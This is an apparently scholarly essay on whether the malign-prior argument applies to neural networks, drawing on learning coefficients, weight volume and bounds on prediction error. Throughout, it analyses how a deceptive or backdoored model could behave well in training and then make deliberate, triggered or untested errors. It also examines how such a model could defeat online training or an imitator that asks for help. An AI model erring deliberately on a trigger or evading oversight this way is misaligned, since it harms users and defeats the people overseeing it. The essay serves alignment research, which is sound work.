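The sign of the difference is harder to determine. Suppose the malign network reaches each answer by planning. It represents its goal, works out that it is in training, and concludes that it should answer well. If a small change to the planner's weights would make the answer worse, training has to hold those weights at precise values, and each can add as much as 1/2 to the coefficient. An intended network that computes the answer directly has no planner weights to add to its coefficient.

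However, this disadvantage disappears to the extent that ordinary prediction uses the same mechanisms. A language model that predicts what people write has to represent goals and plans to some degree, because people have them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that subgoals useful for many purposes, such as gaining resources, may be among the patterns that large networks reliably discover in data. If the intended network also contains a planner, the malign network needs extra precision only in the part that directs planning towards its own goal.

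The malign solution could have the lower coefficient. If the rules of good behaviour are long and detailed, the intended network may need many precisely set weights to store them. A malign network could instead work out some of those rules from its general understanding of what its trainers want. Kosoy makes the same kind of argument about imitating people, but with bits in place of λ. Redundancy could also lower the malign solution's coefficient, since a planner that checks its conclusions in several ways might tolerate small errors in its weights, much as the error-correcting program tolerates misreadings.

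Nobody seems to have measured the difference. One obstacle is the lack of a suitable network. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) explains that researchers can't readily obtain models that reason deceptively, so they study backdoored networks, which behave abnormally when a particular trigger appears in the input. One could estimate the learning coefficients of a backdoored network and a clean one with equal loss on ordinary data. But people usually install a backdoor by training on examples that contain the trigger. The learning coefficient depends on the training distribution, so it matters whether the measurement includes those examples. A deceptive network, by contrast, could wait for an input that never appeared in its training data.

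### Errors on inputs that training never contains

A network with two weights is enough to show what happens there. Its output is ax + us(x), where s(x) is 1 on one special input and 0 on every input that occurs in training. The correct value of a is a₀ and the correct value of u is 0. With Gaussian noise and suitable units, the excess loss is

K(a, u) = (a − a₀)².

The weight u doesn't appear in the loss. Only a adds to the coefficient, so it is 1/2 near every perfect solution, whatever the value of u. If the prior treats the two weights as independent, the posterior distribution of u is the same as its prior distribution, however many training examples there are. Suppose u has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the output on the special input is dangerously wrong when u is above 1 or below −1. The probability of a dangerous error is then 32% both before training and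 after 10^8 examples.

The learning coefficient therefore neither penalises nor favours errors confined to unseen inputs. The rule in *Patterning* does not rank the solutions here, because they have equal coefficients as well as equal loss. The prior still favours u = 0 over u = 5 by a factor of about 270,000 in density, and this factor stays the same as n grows. Murfet's leading-term argument gives no reason to neglect the prior here, because the log n terms cancel.

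Real networks differ from this example because they process familiar and unfamiliar inputs with largely the same weights. What a network learns in training therefore affects its answers on new inputs, so a designer can't usually expect an error rate of 32% on them. The network also needs some way to recognise a chosen input if it is to get that input wrong and similar ones right.

A mechanism for recognising a special input need not increase the learning coefficient, λ. The talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* gives the example of a dead neuron, a ReLU unit that outputs zero on every input. Its outgoing weights have no effect, so they can take any value. A recognition unit could output zero on every training input, with some margin, but activate on the special one. Small changes to its incoming weights would leave its output at zero on the training inputs. The loss would be as flat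 in those directions as it is for a dead neuron, and the learning coefficient would be the same.

The mechanism still carries a penalty in the prior, because most settings of the incoming weights don't single out that input. If only a fraction 2^(−300) of the prior volume does so, the penalty is 208 nats at every n. The penalty for extra program length likewise stays fixed as data accumulate. A penalty based on description length, or something close to it, therefore applies again to exactly the part of the network that training never exercises.

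The same holds if the special input is extremely rare in training instead of absent. If it appears with a frequency of 10^(−10), the excess loss becomes (a − a₀)² + 10^(−10)u², and the coefficient rises from 1/2 to 1 because both weights now matter in the limit. But 10^8 examples are far too few for that limit to describe the posterior. A value of u that adds 7 nats to the loss each time the input appears adds an expected total of 7 × 10^8 × 10^(−10), or 0.07 nats, so the posterior of u is still almost the same as the prior.

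A loss of 7 nats is severe, since it means giving a probability of about 1 in 1,100 to an answer that the intended solution gave a probability close to 1. In 99% of datasets of this size, however, the input never appears, so the error adds nothing to the training loss. If the solution that makes the error had a coefficient lower by 5 for some other reason, it would have more posterior weight than the intended solution until the dataset reached about 190 billion examples.

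### What the prior has to supply

Under the definition that applies to M, a malign hypothesis makes errors that serve a goal, so a trigger that produces a wrong answer is not enough. The network also needs a planner that represents the goal and works out which error would serve it. The planner, too, could stay inactive during training and start only when the special input arrives. The learning coefficient would not penalise it, but the training data would not help to build it either. Its weights would keep their prior distribution, like u in the example, and a random draw from that distribution almost never produces a working planner. If working planners fill a fraction 2^(−10,000) of the relevant prior volume, training leaves that fraction unchanged.

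A planner that helps to produce good predictions is different, because the data favour weights that make it work, and the precision it requires counts towards λ. If it needs more precision than the intended solution at equal loss, its posterior odds relative to that solution fall by a factor that grows with n, and if it needs less, they rise at the same rate. Geometry therefore determines which solution is favoured when the two work differently on the training inputs and their λ values differ enough to outweigh the constants.

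The hardest case for this approach is a network in which prediction already requires the planner, and the malign version differs only in a goal that changes nothing until the special input arrives. Both versions then need the planner, so its complexity doesn't count against the malign one. If the weights that hold the goal are also free to vary in training, the two solutions have equal loss and equal learning coefficients, and the odds depend on how much prior volume each fills. Suppose the malign goal and its trigger require 100 bits more than the intended behaviour. The intended solution is then favoured by about 10^30 to 1, and more data of the same kind will not change those odds. If the intended behaviour requires the extra 100 bits instead, the malign solution has the same advantage. We can't tell from the learning coefficient which case holds for a given network, because that depends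 on which functions the network's architecture and prior make common.

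## Does a neural network's prior contain the programs the argument needs?

If two networks make the same predictions in training and have equal learning coefficients, the posterior favours the one that filled more of the parameter space before training. Applying Christiano's argument to networks therefore requires showing that short malign programs fill a lot of that space. Troiani and Murfet connect M with neural networks in the opposite direction, by proving that M contains Bayesian learning with a network.

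### A program that imitates a Bayesian network

Troiani and Murfet distinguish two kinds of program in M. The code of a deterministic program fixes everything the program prints. A sampler reads its code and then uses the rest of its input as random bits. One such sampler could draw parameters w from a neural network's prior and print data with the probabilities that w gives.

But a real number has infinitely many digits, so no program can finish drawing w. A program could draw from a finite grid, but a grid fine enough for a thousand examples is too coarse for a million, because small errors in the log probabilities add up. Using a different program for each sample size n would not help, because specifying n takes about log₂ n bits for most n. That is the same order of magnitude as the λ log n term Troiani and Murfet want to find, so they need a single program that works for every n.

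Their program avoids the problem by shrinking its cell as examples arrive. The cell starts as the whole parameter space. To shrink it, the program cuts it in half along every dimension and keeps one of the pieces, chosen with probability proportional to that piece's prior mass. The program repeats this often enough to keep the error in the log probability of example t within 1/t².

In their worked example, w₁ and w₂ lie between 0 and 1 with a uniform prior, and each example is one bit, with

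p(1 | w) = (4 + w₁ + w₂)/16.

The number of halvings before example t is the smallest whole number j for which 2^(j+1) ≥ t². The centres in the table come from one possible run.

| Example | Halvings so far | Possible cells | Centre of the cell | Probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | 0.313 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | (1/4, 1/4) | 0.281 |
| 3 | 3 | 64 | (1/16, 3/16) | 0.266 |
| 4 | 3 | 64 | (1/16, 3/16) | 0.266 |

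By example 100, the program has made 13 halvings and is in one of 67 million cells. Its output probabilities stay close to the Bayesian model's. Averaged over all runs, its output begins with 01 with probability 0.2148, while the exact evidence for 01, computed by integrating over w₁ and w₂, is 0.2142.

For every string z of n examples, the program's probability stays within a factor of e^(π²/6) of Zₙ in either direction. If the program's description has ℓ bits, dominance then gives

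M(z) ≥ 2^(−ℓ) e^(−π²/6) Zₙ,

so −log M(z) exceeds the network's free energy by at most a constant. The constant includes ℓ log 2, the cost of describing the model. In the example only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the predictions, so the best parameters form a line and λ is 1/2. After a million examples λ log n is about 7 nats, far less than the 693 nats that a 1,000-bit description would add. For a network with a λ of a million, λ log n would be about 14 million nats and the same description would hardly matter.

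The inequality between M and Zₙ requires fewer assumptions than Watanabe's formula. It holds for every string, so the examples don't have to be independent. The model doesn't have to be analytic either, but its probabilities must be computable, must not change too abruptly with w, and must never fall below some positive number η. A language model with bounded weights that assigns probabilities to texts of a fixed length can meet these conditions.

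### Why the converse fails

Troiani and Murfet do not discuss malign programs, so any consequences for Christiano's argument are inferred from their theorem. M is a sum over programs. A network supplies some of the terms through its sampler, and a program that simulates a civilisation supplies another, but this doesn't imply that the network contains the civilisation.

The two-parameter model shows how far apart the priors can be. It never gives a 1 a probability above 3/8, so it gives a thousand ones in a row a probability of at most (3/8)^1000, or about 10^(−426). If a program that prints ones forever takes 100 bits, M gives the same string a probability of at least about 10^(−30), and the ratio of M's probability to the model's grows without limit as the string gets longer. The same happens with every model the theorem covers. No outcome's probability falls below η, so none can exceed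 1 − η, and the probability of any particular sequence shrinks exponentially with its length, while M's probability for a computable sequence never falls below a fixed positive level.

The theorem does imply that if a region of a network's parameter space holds malign solutions, M contains them too. The sampler sometimes draws parameters from that region, so the solutions' weight in M is at least about 2^(−ℓ) times the region's prior probability, though this may be tiny compared with the rest of M. But Christiano's argument starts from M, and applying it to a network requires the converse, that every short program the network could run occupies at least some minimum volume of parameter space.

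### Storing a program in the weights

Bushnaq suggested in the discussion by Lucius and colleagues that simple functions fill more of the parameter space, and later tried to prove something close to this. *Proof idea* sketches a proof for a transformer that feeds its output back into its input for many passes.

A few of the transformer's blocks simulate a universal machine with limited time and memory, and the others store its program. A shorter program leaves more of the storage free to vary, so a uniform prior over weights gives it more probability, just as unread bits do in bounded induction. Bushnaq concedes that real transformers are not fully universal, because they eventually run out of ways to label positions in the text, but he points out that real computers have finite memory too.

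The proposal depends on how many weights it takes to store one bit. Let p be a program that fits within the limits, K(p) its length on the simulated machine, and f the number of bits in each network parameter. Bushnaq's provisional bound on how much more the network loses than p, in bits and up to a constant, is

f × [A + (4.5 + 2.5d) K(p)],

where A is the number of parameters needed to simulate the machine and d is the width of the residual stream, the list of numbers that one block passes to the next for each token. With d = 1,000, each bit of program takes about 2,500 parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, that is about 40,000 bits of network description for one bit of program. A network with 10^11 parameters and a width of 10,000 could store about 4 million bits, or 500 kilobytes.

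Bushnaq called the construction "stupidly inefficient" and hoped to reduce the factor to 1, but had no proof that this was possible. In December 2025 he added a note to *Proof idea* saying that the post contains many mistakes and that his later post for Goodfire supersedes it. The figure of 4.5 + 2.5d is therefore only a rough estimate, and the later post doesn't give a new one.

A factor of this size matters because the malign hypothesis's supposed advantage is that its program is shorter. Suppose that the malign program takes 300 bits and the intended one 500, as in the invented ledger for M, and that both could run within the limits. If a network could compute only by running stored programs, the malign one would need about 500,000 fewer parameters, which would make its advantage much larger.

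But a network can also compute a function directly, without simulating a machine. Bushnaq's construction would guarantee the malign program only the volume that remains after fixing the simulator's parameters and about 750,000 more. If ordinary layers could make the intended predictions with 500,000 fixed parameters of the same precision, the intended function would fill more volume than the construction guarantees for the malign one. The malign function might also have a direct implementation that fixes fewer parameters. The 200-bit difference in program length therefore doesn't determine which function is more probable under the network's prior.

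### Program length and the learning coefficient

*Proof idea* describes the learning coefficient of a recurrent network as "sort of" its Kolmogorov complexity. For a network that runs only once per input, Bushnaq expects it to be more closely related to circuit complexity, the size of the smallest circuit that computes the function. Such a network can't repeat a step by looping, so every step of the computation adds to the complexity.

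In the comments on *Proof idea*, Murfet objected to treating λ and Kolmogorov complexity as the same quantity. The length of a stored program, multiplied by the number of parameters needed per bit, is only an upper bound on the local learning coefficient. The whole network's coefficient is the smallest among its perfect solutions, and another solution may have a much smaller coefficient than the shortest stored program.

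Bushnaq agreed that his wording had been misleading and compared the situation to translating between programming languages. A program can always run in a second language through a simulator of the first. This limits the length of the program's shortest version in the second language, but that version usually doesn't use the simulator.

He expected that for parameters of unlimited precision, f in the bound would become roughly (log n)/2. At a width of 1,000, λ for a 300-bit program would then be at most about 376,000 plus half the number of simulator parameters. The true coefficient could be far lower. Murfet noted that error correction had lowered it in his work on Turing machines with noisy code. Bushnaq added that one real-valued parameter can in principle store any number of bits, although he had found it surprisingly difficult to design a network that uses less than one effective parameter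 per bit.

Murfet also gave an inequality in the other direction. Start with a parameter setting whose excess loss is below ε, and refine it until the excess loss is below η. Each halving of the tolerance takes about λ bits, so

K(refined setting | rough setting) ≤ λ log₂(ε/η),

apart from a correction for the multiplicity. With λ = 1,000, reducing the tolerance by a factor of a million takes about 20,000 bits. This bound omits the cost of the rough setting and of the architecture, and either may be large. That is how Lau and colleagues' lookup table can have a coefficient of 1/16 and an enormous Kolmogorov complexity: their model contains the table before any learning begins.

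### Agreement on every input

Unlike the error bound in the Goodfire post, the learning coefficient also doesn't depend on what a network does outside its training distribution. The bound limits the Bayesian network's extra loss over a chosen setting w to nε + C(w, ε) bits, where C(w, ε) = log₂(V / V(w, ε)) and V(w, ε) is the volume of settings that match w to within ε on every possible input. The learning coefficient comes from the volume of settings whose average excess loss on the training distribution is below ε. A network that copies w throughout training and gives a false answer to one special input counts towards this second volume but not towards V(w, ε).

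In the network with output ax + us(x), the weight u adds nothing to the learning coefficient, but it must be close to zero for the network to match the intended solution on every input. If u must lie within 0.01 of zero and has a normal prior with standard deviation 1, only 0.8% of the prior falls in that range, so C is 7 bits larger than it would be without the special input.

Singular learning theory makes ε shrink like 1/n because it concerns the limit of unlimited data. In Bushnaq's bound, ε can take any value, and the best choice balances the two terms, C(w, ε) and nε. Suppose C(w, ε) behaves like 1,000 log₂(1/ε). With 10^8 examples, the best ε is about 1.4 × 10^(−5), which makes C about 16,100 bits and nε about 1,400. It is an open question whether C behaves like this in real networks, and whether the sampling methods that estimate λ could also estimate C.

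Bushnaq guesses that C is usually smaller than the corresponding quantity for the training distribution, but this appears to be a slip. When w fits the training distribution perfectly, any setting that agrees with w on every input also fits it, so V(w, ε) is the smaller volume and C is the larger number of bits.

C is more useful than the learning coefficient for Christiano's argument. A malign function and the intended one differ on some input, so they occupy separate volumes once ε is small enough, even if they share a learning coefficient. The comparison between program lengths in M would apply to a network if C tracked program length.

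### The two conjectures

The Goodfire post divides this question into two conjectures. The first is that bounded induction predicts about as well as any network setting w, with an extra loss of at most C(w, ε), plus the length of the architecture's description and an allowance for limited precision. The second is that a Bayesian network predicts about as well as any program p within the limits, with an extra loss of at most the length of p, plus nε and a fixed number of bits for implementing the universal machine in the network. If both are true, replacing programs with networks changes little more than switching programming languages does.

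Bushnaq expects something like the first conjecture to be true, and Troiani and Murfet have since proved a version of it for M, which has no limits on time or memory. Christiano's argument needs the second conjecture, the converse of the first, which Bushnaq thinks is probably false for arbitrary architectures. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials resembles one over programs.

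He originally thought that the second conjecture would hold for any architecture able to simulate a bounded universal machine. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can do this, but he couldn't complete the proof for them. He explains the difficulty in a reply to a reader of the Goodfire post. If each bit of the program has its own ReLU neuron, a short program leaves spare neurons that must not interfere with the computation. A large negative bias keeps a neuron's output at zero, and its other weights can then take almost any value. But the bias has to stay large and negative, and the incoming weights must stay too small to overcome it.

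Suppose, for illustration, that a network has 1,000 neurons available to store a program, that storing one bit in a neuron restricts its weights by 40 bits, and that keeping a spare neuron silent restricts its weights by 2 bits. A 300-bit program then takes up 300 × 40 + 700 × 2 = 13,400 bits of volume, and a 301-bit program takes up 13,438. Each extra bit of program therefore takes up 38 bits of volume, where the conjecture allows only one. The loss would be one bit of volume per bit of program, with no further loss, only if the weights of spare neurons were unrestricted and storing a bit restricted a neuron's weights by just one bit.

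The reader asked whether filling every weight with code, leaving none spare, would help. Bushnaq answered that this would be enough for a proof but is probably even harder to arrange. Another suggestion was to spread the same computation over redundant features. Bushnaq replied that people already know several ways simple computations leave parameters free, but that these don't provide enough freedom. He had not tried to prove the conjecture for recurrent networks.

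Even if both conjectures were proved, the malign hypothesis might not keep its advantage. Suppose the proofs work by comparing volumes, with a fixed overhead of 5,000 bits in each direction. A function's volume in the network could then be up to 2^5,000 times larger or smaller than its weight in bounded induction. The log odds between two functions could therefore shift by up to 10,000 bits, enough to reverse a 200-bit lead. The second conjecture would set a minimum for the malign function's volume, but putting an upper limit on the intended function's volume would also require the first.

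The learned-goal version of the argument doesn't depend on the second conjecture in the way the simulated-world version does. Training could produce a planner from ordinary layers, without a universal machine or stored code. But anyone who argues that such a planner is common in the prior because it has a short description still has to show that description length is linked to volume.

### Later theorems about transformers

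Two later papers prove close relations between transformers and Kolmogorov complexity, but neither proves the second conjecture for an ordinary prior.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, construct a transformer whose layers simulate a universal machine while extra tokens at the start of the input hold the program. They choose a prior that assigns probability 2^(−ℓ) to the weights encoding an ℓ-bit program and zero to all other weights. As the limits on time and memory increase, the length of the shortest combined description of the model and the data approaches the optimum that Kolmogorov complexity defines, up to a constant. They also show that a more practical prior, built from adjustable Gaussian distributions, can achieve the same guarantee.

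These results show that some prior over transformer weights gives short programs as much probability as the argument needs. But Shaw and colleagues choose the prior for that purpose, so the theorem doesn't apply to the uniform prior in Bushnaq's conjecture. They also regard simulating a Turing machine as an inefficient use of a transformer, and treat the construction mainly as an upper bound on the length of the best description.

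Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses a more familiar preference, the one for small weights. Engineers often train networks with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Musat studies transformers that apply the same block repeatedly, have an unlimited supply of working memory, and store each weight as a multiple of a fixed step δ. Among all such networks that compute a function f, the smallest possible sum of squared weights, divided by δ², approaches

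K(f) / log₂ K(f)

as K(f) grows, in the sense that the ratio of the two tends to one. If every non-zero weight has the smallest allowed size, the sum simply counts the non-zero weights. A function with a complexity of a million bits then needs about 50,000 of them. Each can account for about 20 bits because its position in the network carries information as well as its value.

By Bushnaq's provisional estimate, a million-bit program would take about 2.5 billion parameters in a transformer of width 1,000. The numbers differ so much partly because they measure different things. Musat counts nonzero weights. The other weights add nothing to the norm, but they have to stay at zero because the pattern of zeros holds the information. A network can therefore have a very small norm and still occupy very little volume of parameter space.

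Musat's theorem also concerns only the best network for each function, while the posterior depends on all the networks that compute that function. His preliminary investigation suggests that full posteriors under common priors, such as Gaussian ones, are unlikely to match the posterior under the universal prior.

A training process that always found the smallest suitable network would come closer to Christiano's setting, because Musat's networks have no limit on their running time. Even then, an approximation that is accurate only up to a ratio tending to one might not preserve a 200-bit difference in complexity. If two functions have complexities of 1,000,000 and 1,000,200 bits, their predicted norms differ by about 0.02%, so a 0.1% error in the approximation could reverse their order.

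## Do bounds on prediction error rule out rare deliberate errors?

Even if a malign hypothesis starts with more weight than the intended one, the bound on bounded induction's total log loss still holds. In April 2025, two commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* disagreed about whether this bound makes the method safe. One, who had proposed a version of the method, trusted the bound. The other replied that a program with goals could stay within it and wait any length of time before making a false prediction that served those goals. He offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining how the bound could exclude such programs.

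The proposer pointed out that the bound covers every prediction the method will ever make, not just those in the long run. But even if we ignore the proposer's caveat about programs that tamper with the hardware, the opponent seems to be right, because a limit on total loss leaves room for a few serious errors.

### How many errors a lead can absorb

In the invented ledger for M, the malign hypothesis led by 200 bits. Suppose that the intended hypothesis gives every true outcome a probability near 1, and that the malign one makes the same predictions except when it errs deliberately. Each time the malign hypothesis gives the true outcome a probability of only 1/1,000, it loses log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of its lead. It can therefore make about 20 such errors before its lead is gone.

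The inductor follows the malign hypothesis through nearly all of its errors. After 19 errors, the malign hypothesis still leads by 10.7 bits, or about 1,600 to 1, so on the 20th error the inductor gives the true outcome a probability of only 0.16%. If there were a 21st error, the inductor would give the true outcome 38%.

| Probability the malign hypothesis gives the true outcome | Loss per error | Errors that use up a 200-bit lead |
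|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 200 |
| 1/10 | 3.3 bits | 60 |
| 1/1,000 | 10 bits | 20 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 20 bits | 10 |

Adding more malign hypotheses doesn't raise the limit on the inductor's overall loss. If the intended program is 500 bits long, the inductor can lose at most 500 bits more than that program does. It loses about 10 bits each time it gives the true outcome a probability of 1/1,000, so the bound allows about 50 such errors. But if a good predictor of human text takes 10^9 bits to write down, the same bound allows about 100 million such errors.

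These figures also assume that the malign hypothesis can't regain the bits it loses. Under a time limit, the intended hypothesis may only approximate the true source, and a better reasoner could beat it on ordinary predictions. A malign hypothesis that gained 0.001 bits per prediction would gain 10 bits every 10,000 predictions. It could then make one serious error in every 10,000 predictions forever without reducing its lead, and the inductor would still satisfy the bound.

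The bound doesn't take into account how much each outcome matters. An error of 10 bits about tomorrow's rain uses up as much of the limit as an error of 10 bits about whether a new machine is safe to switch on. If no single error can cost the user more than $1,000, then 20 errors cost at most $20,000, and the guarantee is useful. But if one error can do irreversible harm, the guarantee is of little use, because a malign hypothesis can use its whole lead on that error.

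Some false predictions are never tested. The opponent mentioned predictions about options that the user is unlikely to choose. Suppose a user asks what would happen under plans A and B, and the inductor falsely predicts that A would end in disaster. The user chooses B, so nobody observes the outcome of A, and no hypothesis loses weight. A malign hypothesis could steer decisions this way any number of times.

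### When the weights stop changing

In bounded induction, an error lowers the posterior probability of the hypothesis that made it, because the inductor updates after every outcome. Developers often fix a neural network's weights before releasing it. Errors after that point don't lower the network's probability in any posterior, so the limit of 20 no longer applies. The network can keep making errors until somebody notices and withdraws or retrains it.

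The learning coefficient, λ, gives a rough estimate of how much a Bayesian learner's predictions differ from the source's on inputs that resemble the training data. When some parameter setting matches the source, the learner's total extra loss after n examples is about λ log n, so the next example adds about λ/n. With λ = 10^6 and n = 10^13, that is 10^(−7) nats. Giving the correct outcome a probability of only 1/1,000 adds 6.9 nats, so on average such errors can affect at most about one prediction in 70 million. If the learner stops updating, the rate stays the same, and the bound allows about 14 million errors over another 10^15 predictions. If it continues to update, its extra loss over the same predictions is about 4.6 million nats, which allows about 670,000 errors. Neither figure limits errors on inputs that never occur in training.

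Developers can restore part of the penalty by continuing to train the model while it is in use. In *All of Jeremy Gillen's Comments + Replies*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that this online training can make even a scheming model perform well on average by its developers' metrics. But he said the model could still behave arbitrarily badly in a few actions or over a short period. Gillen replied that average performance means very little if it leaves room for occasional mistakes that the model can plausibly get away with. Online training also needs somebody to supply the right answer, so the model still isn't penalized for an error that nobody detects.

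### An imitator that asks for help

Michael Cohen, who had argued with Christiano about M, worked with Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda on a program meant to stop a deliberate error before it has any effect. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), the program learns to imitate a demonstrator, such as a person doing a job. The world never resets, so the program can't undo a bad action and try again.

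The imitator starts with a countable set of models of the demonstrator and a prior over them. It updates only on actions that the demonstrator chose. At each step it ranks the models by posterior weight and selects every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any selected model assigns, and it takes the action with that probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator queries the demonstrator, who chooses the action.

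Suppose that two harmless models give action B probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, and a malign model gives it 0.95 in order to bring it about. The only other action, A, then gets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05. If the malign model held nearly all the posterior, an ordinary Bayesian imitator would choose B about 95% of the time. The conservative imitator chooses B with probability 0.1 and A with probability 0.05, and defers to the demonstrator with the remaining 0.85. If the first model is the true one and the demonstrator then picks A, the malign model's posterior weight falls by about 4 bits relative to the first model's.

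As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among the top models, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to choose a given action on its own. When the imitator asks for help, the demonstrator chooses the action, which adds at most the demonstrator's probability again. So if the demonstrator would take a disastrous action with a probability of one in a billion at some step, the imitator's probability at that step is at most two in a billion, whatever the malign models predict. A bound on total loss doesn't protect individual decisions in this way.

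The protection depends on keeping the true model in the top set. Let w be its prior weight. Cohen and colleagues prove that it stays in the set at every step, forever, with a probability of at least

1 − α/w.

Malign models can't defeat this by imitating the demonstrator perfectly for a long time. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that presented the paper, Cohen explained that the inverse of the true model's posterior weight never rises in expectation. If the true model starts with weight w, a standard inequality then implies that the chance of its weight ever falling to α is at most α/w. With w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, the true model has at most a 1% chance of dropping out.

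An imitator that always asked for help would also be safe, so the result matters only if requests become rare. Write θ for the probability of asking at a given step and |A| for the number of possible actions. Then the expected sum of θ³ over all steps, out to infinity, is at most

|A| α^(−3) (24/w + 12).

The imitator may keep asking forever, but it asks less and less often. Two further theorems concern whole sequences of events and assume that the world reacts to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The first limits how far events can differ from what the demonstrator would have produced. The second shows that as an event's probability under the demonstrator goes to zero, its probability under the imitator does too, though perhaps far more slowly.

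Cohen and colleagues tested the method on an invented travel agent who chooses four features of a restaurant for each of three fussy clients. A client leaves once there is clear evidence that somebody is choosing with the wrong probabilities. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent and α = 10^(−14). Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. If the models had equal prior weights, the theorem's limit on the sum of θ³ would be about 2 × 10^50. That sum can't exceed the expected number of requests, so the limit was extremely loose here. The test also included no model that erred on purpose, so it shows little about how often malign models would force the imitator to ask for help.

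The theorems require the true demonstrator to be one of the models, with positive prior weight. Cohen and colleagues call this infeasible in many realistic settings, since any computational model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. They hope a close approximation would be enough, but they don't prove it. Designers also have to set α well below the true model's prior weight, w, without knowing w. If the true model takes 500 bits, reducing the failure probability to about one in a million requires an α of about 2^(−520). A model with a tiny share of the posterior can then force a request.

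### How many requests malign models can force

In the discussion, Christiano described a hard case with N equally likely models, one of them right, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. At one unknown decision, all the wrong models output the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a single wrong model predicts that the correct action would be catastrophic. The imitator can't distinguish these situations, so it has to make a request at every decision. The number of requests then grows in proportion to 1/w, which is about 10^150 for a 500-bit model.

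Cohen agreed that no general bound could do better and said that his own was worse. But he considered the case unrealistic at the start of learning, when most wrong models are inaccurate. If models with half the remaining weight predict something else each time, every answer from the demonstrator doubles the weight of the true model, and 500 answers make up for 500 bits. Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest beginning with a series of requests. But a malign model that predicts the demonstrator correctly keeps the same lead over the true model throughout such a series.

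Kosoy sketched a better bound for a simplified problem in which every model is deterministic and there are two possible answers. Let δ be a lower bound on the true model's prior weight and ε an upper bound on the combined weight of all malign models. The learner discards every model lighter than δ. It gives an answer if the models behind it outweigh the others by more than ε, or if no remaining model disagrees, and otherwise it asks. While the surviving models weigh much more than ε, each request eliminates about half of their weight. After that, each request eliminates at least one model of weight δ or more. The total is roughly

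log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If malign models outweigh the true one by 10 bits, ε/δ is about 1,000, which people could manage. If they outweigh it by 200 bits, ε/δ is about 10^60. Asking for help therefore works if the malign models' advantage is small, so the dispute again depends on the comparison of program lengths in Christiano's original argument.

Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more. He said that if models are a trillion bits long, it wouldn't be surprising for the intended model to need 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. Cohen's best guess was that the intended model needs fewer bits, because a treacherous model has to compute the truth and also determine when to deviate from it. Christiano replied that part of a program, written out separately, can be longer than the whole program. For example, a short program may search for a second program and run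 it, and the second may have no description as short as the search. This seems correct about programs in general, but it doesn't establish whether the intended model or the treacherous one is shorter.

Cohen said that even if a single malign model has a billion times the weight of the true one, one request is enough to stop its error. Christiano answered that if one treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the intended one, there should be around 2^100 such models, because spare bits can be added to it. These models wouldn't necessarily require 2^100 separate requests, since those that err at the same moment need only one. The number of requests depends on how widely the models' errors are spread over time.

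Cohen and Christiano didn't settle whether treacherous models would spread their errors out. Cohen saw no reason for them to, because a model that triggered a request would help the models that waited, by using up the demonstrator's patience, but would gain nothing itself. Christiano thought that competent models would avoid erring when many others did, because the imitator is most likely to ask for help then. He argued that if a billion models face a user who will answer only a billion requests, the user should expect to lose at least the value of the billionth-best opportunity for treachery.

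### Whether a neural network could do the same

Evan Hubinger, who led *Risks from Learned Optimization*, at first objected that the construction assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew this objection when another participant explained that Bayesian updating represents the training process, which can select a malign model just as gradient descent might. He still objected on grounds of efficiency. He expected developers to keep using local search, which adjusts one network step by step, because comparing a huge population of models takes far more compute. If local search finds something like the single most probable network, there is no list of top models whose disagreement could prompt a request.

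Cohen accepted that neural networks lack the error bounds his method relies on, and thought this made them a harder case. He suggested building advanced systems from algorithms that do have such bounds, and named gated linear networks, which train without backpropagation, as a candidate. He still thought it important to learn how to avoid malign models in ordinary neural networks. Hubinger doubted that gated linear networks would help, though he said he didn't understand them well.

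Kosoy was more hopeful about ordinary networks. She argued that any effective learning algorithm must approximate Bayesian prediction to some degree, and that developers could train several networks from different random starting points and act only when they agree. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and probably more so as they grow. If ten networks all make the same deliberate error, developers can't detect it from the lowest probability among them. Cohen's proof assumes the true model is in the set, and training more networks of the same kind doesn't guarantee that.

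Kosoy also proposed training a network to abstain. It would train on artificial worlds drawn from a simplicity prior, with a reward for confident correct predictions and none for asking the user. If it behaved well in n such worlds for as long as it was meant to be used, its probability of failing in use would be about 1/n. Hubinger granted that this might work against a network that errs at random, but not against one that errs only after a signal. Such a network could behave perfectly until its input showed that somebody had factored RSA-2048, a published number too large for developers to factor, so they couldn't test the network with that signal.

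In Kosoy's scheme the network would have no such signal, because it would know nothing about the real world during training, and the real world would look like another draw from the same prior. Hubinger thought no competitive system could stay that ignorant, because any internet text would let it work out the year and whether it was still in training. Kosoy answered that Hubinger was rejecting the assumption that the prior contains the real world, on which Cohen's theorem also depends. Kosoy considered this a bigger problem than the difference between deep learning and Bayesian updating.

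## Do trained networks follow the Bayesian posterior, and what do they learn?

Hubinger objects to Cohen's method because developers adjust one network step by step. The same objection applies to any posterior odds between malign and intended solutions. Those odds describe an ideal learner that weighs every parameter setting at once, whereas developers start from random weights and use stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD takes a small random batch of examples and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch. The odds apply to real networks only if SGD finds each solution with roughly its posterior probability.

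### Noise from batches and weights that training ignores

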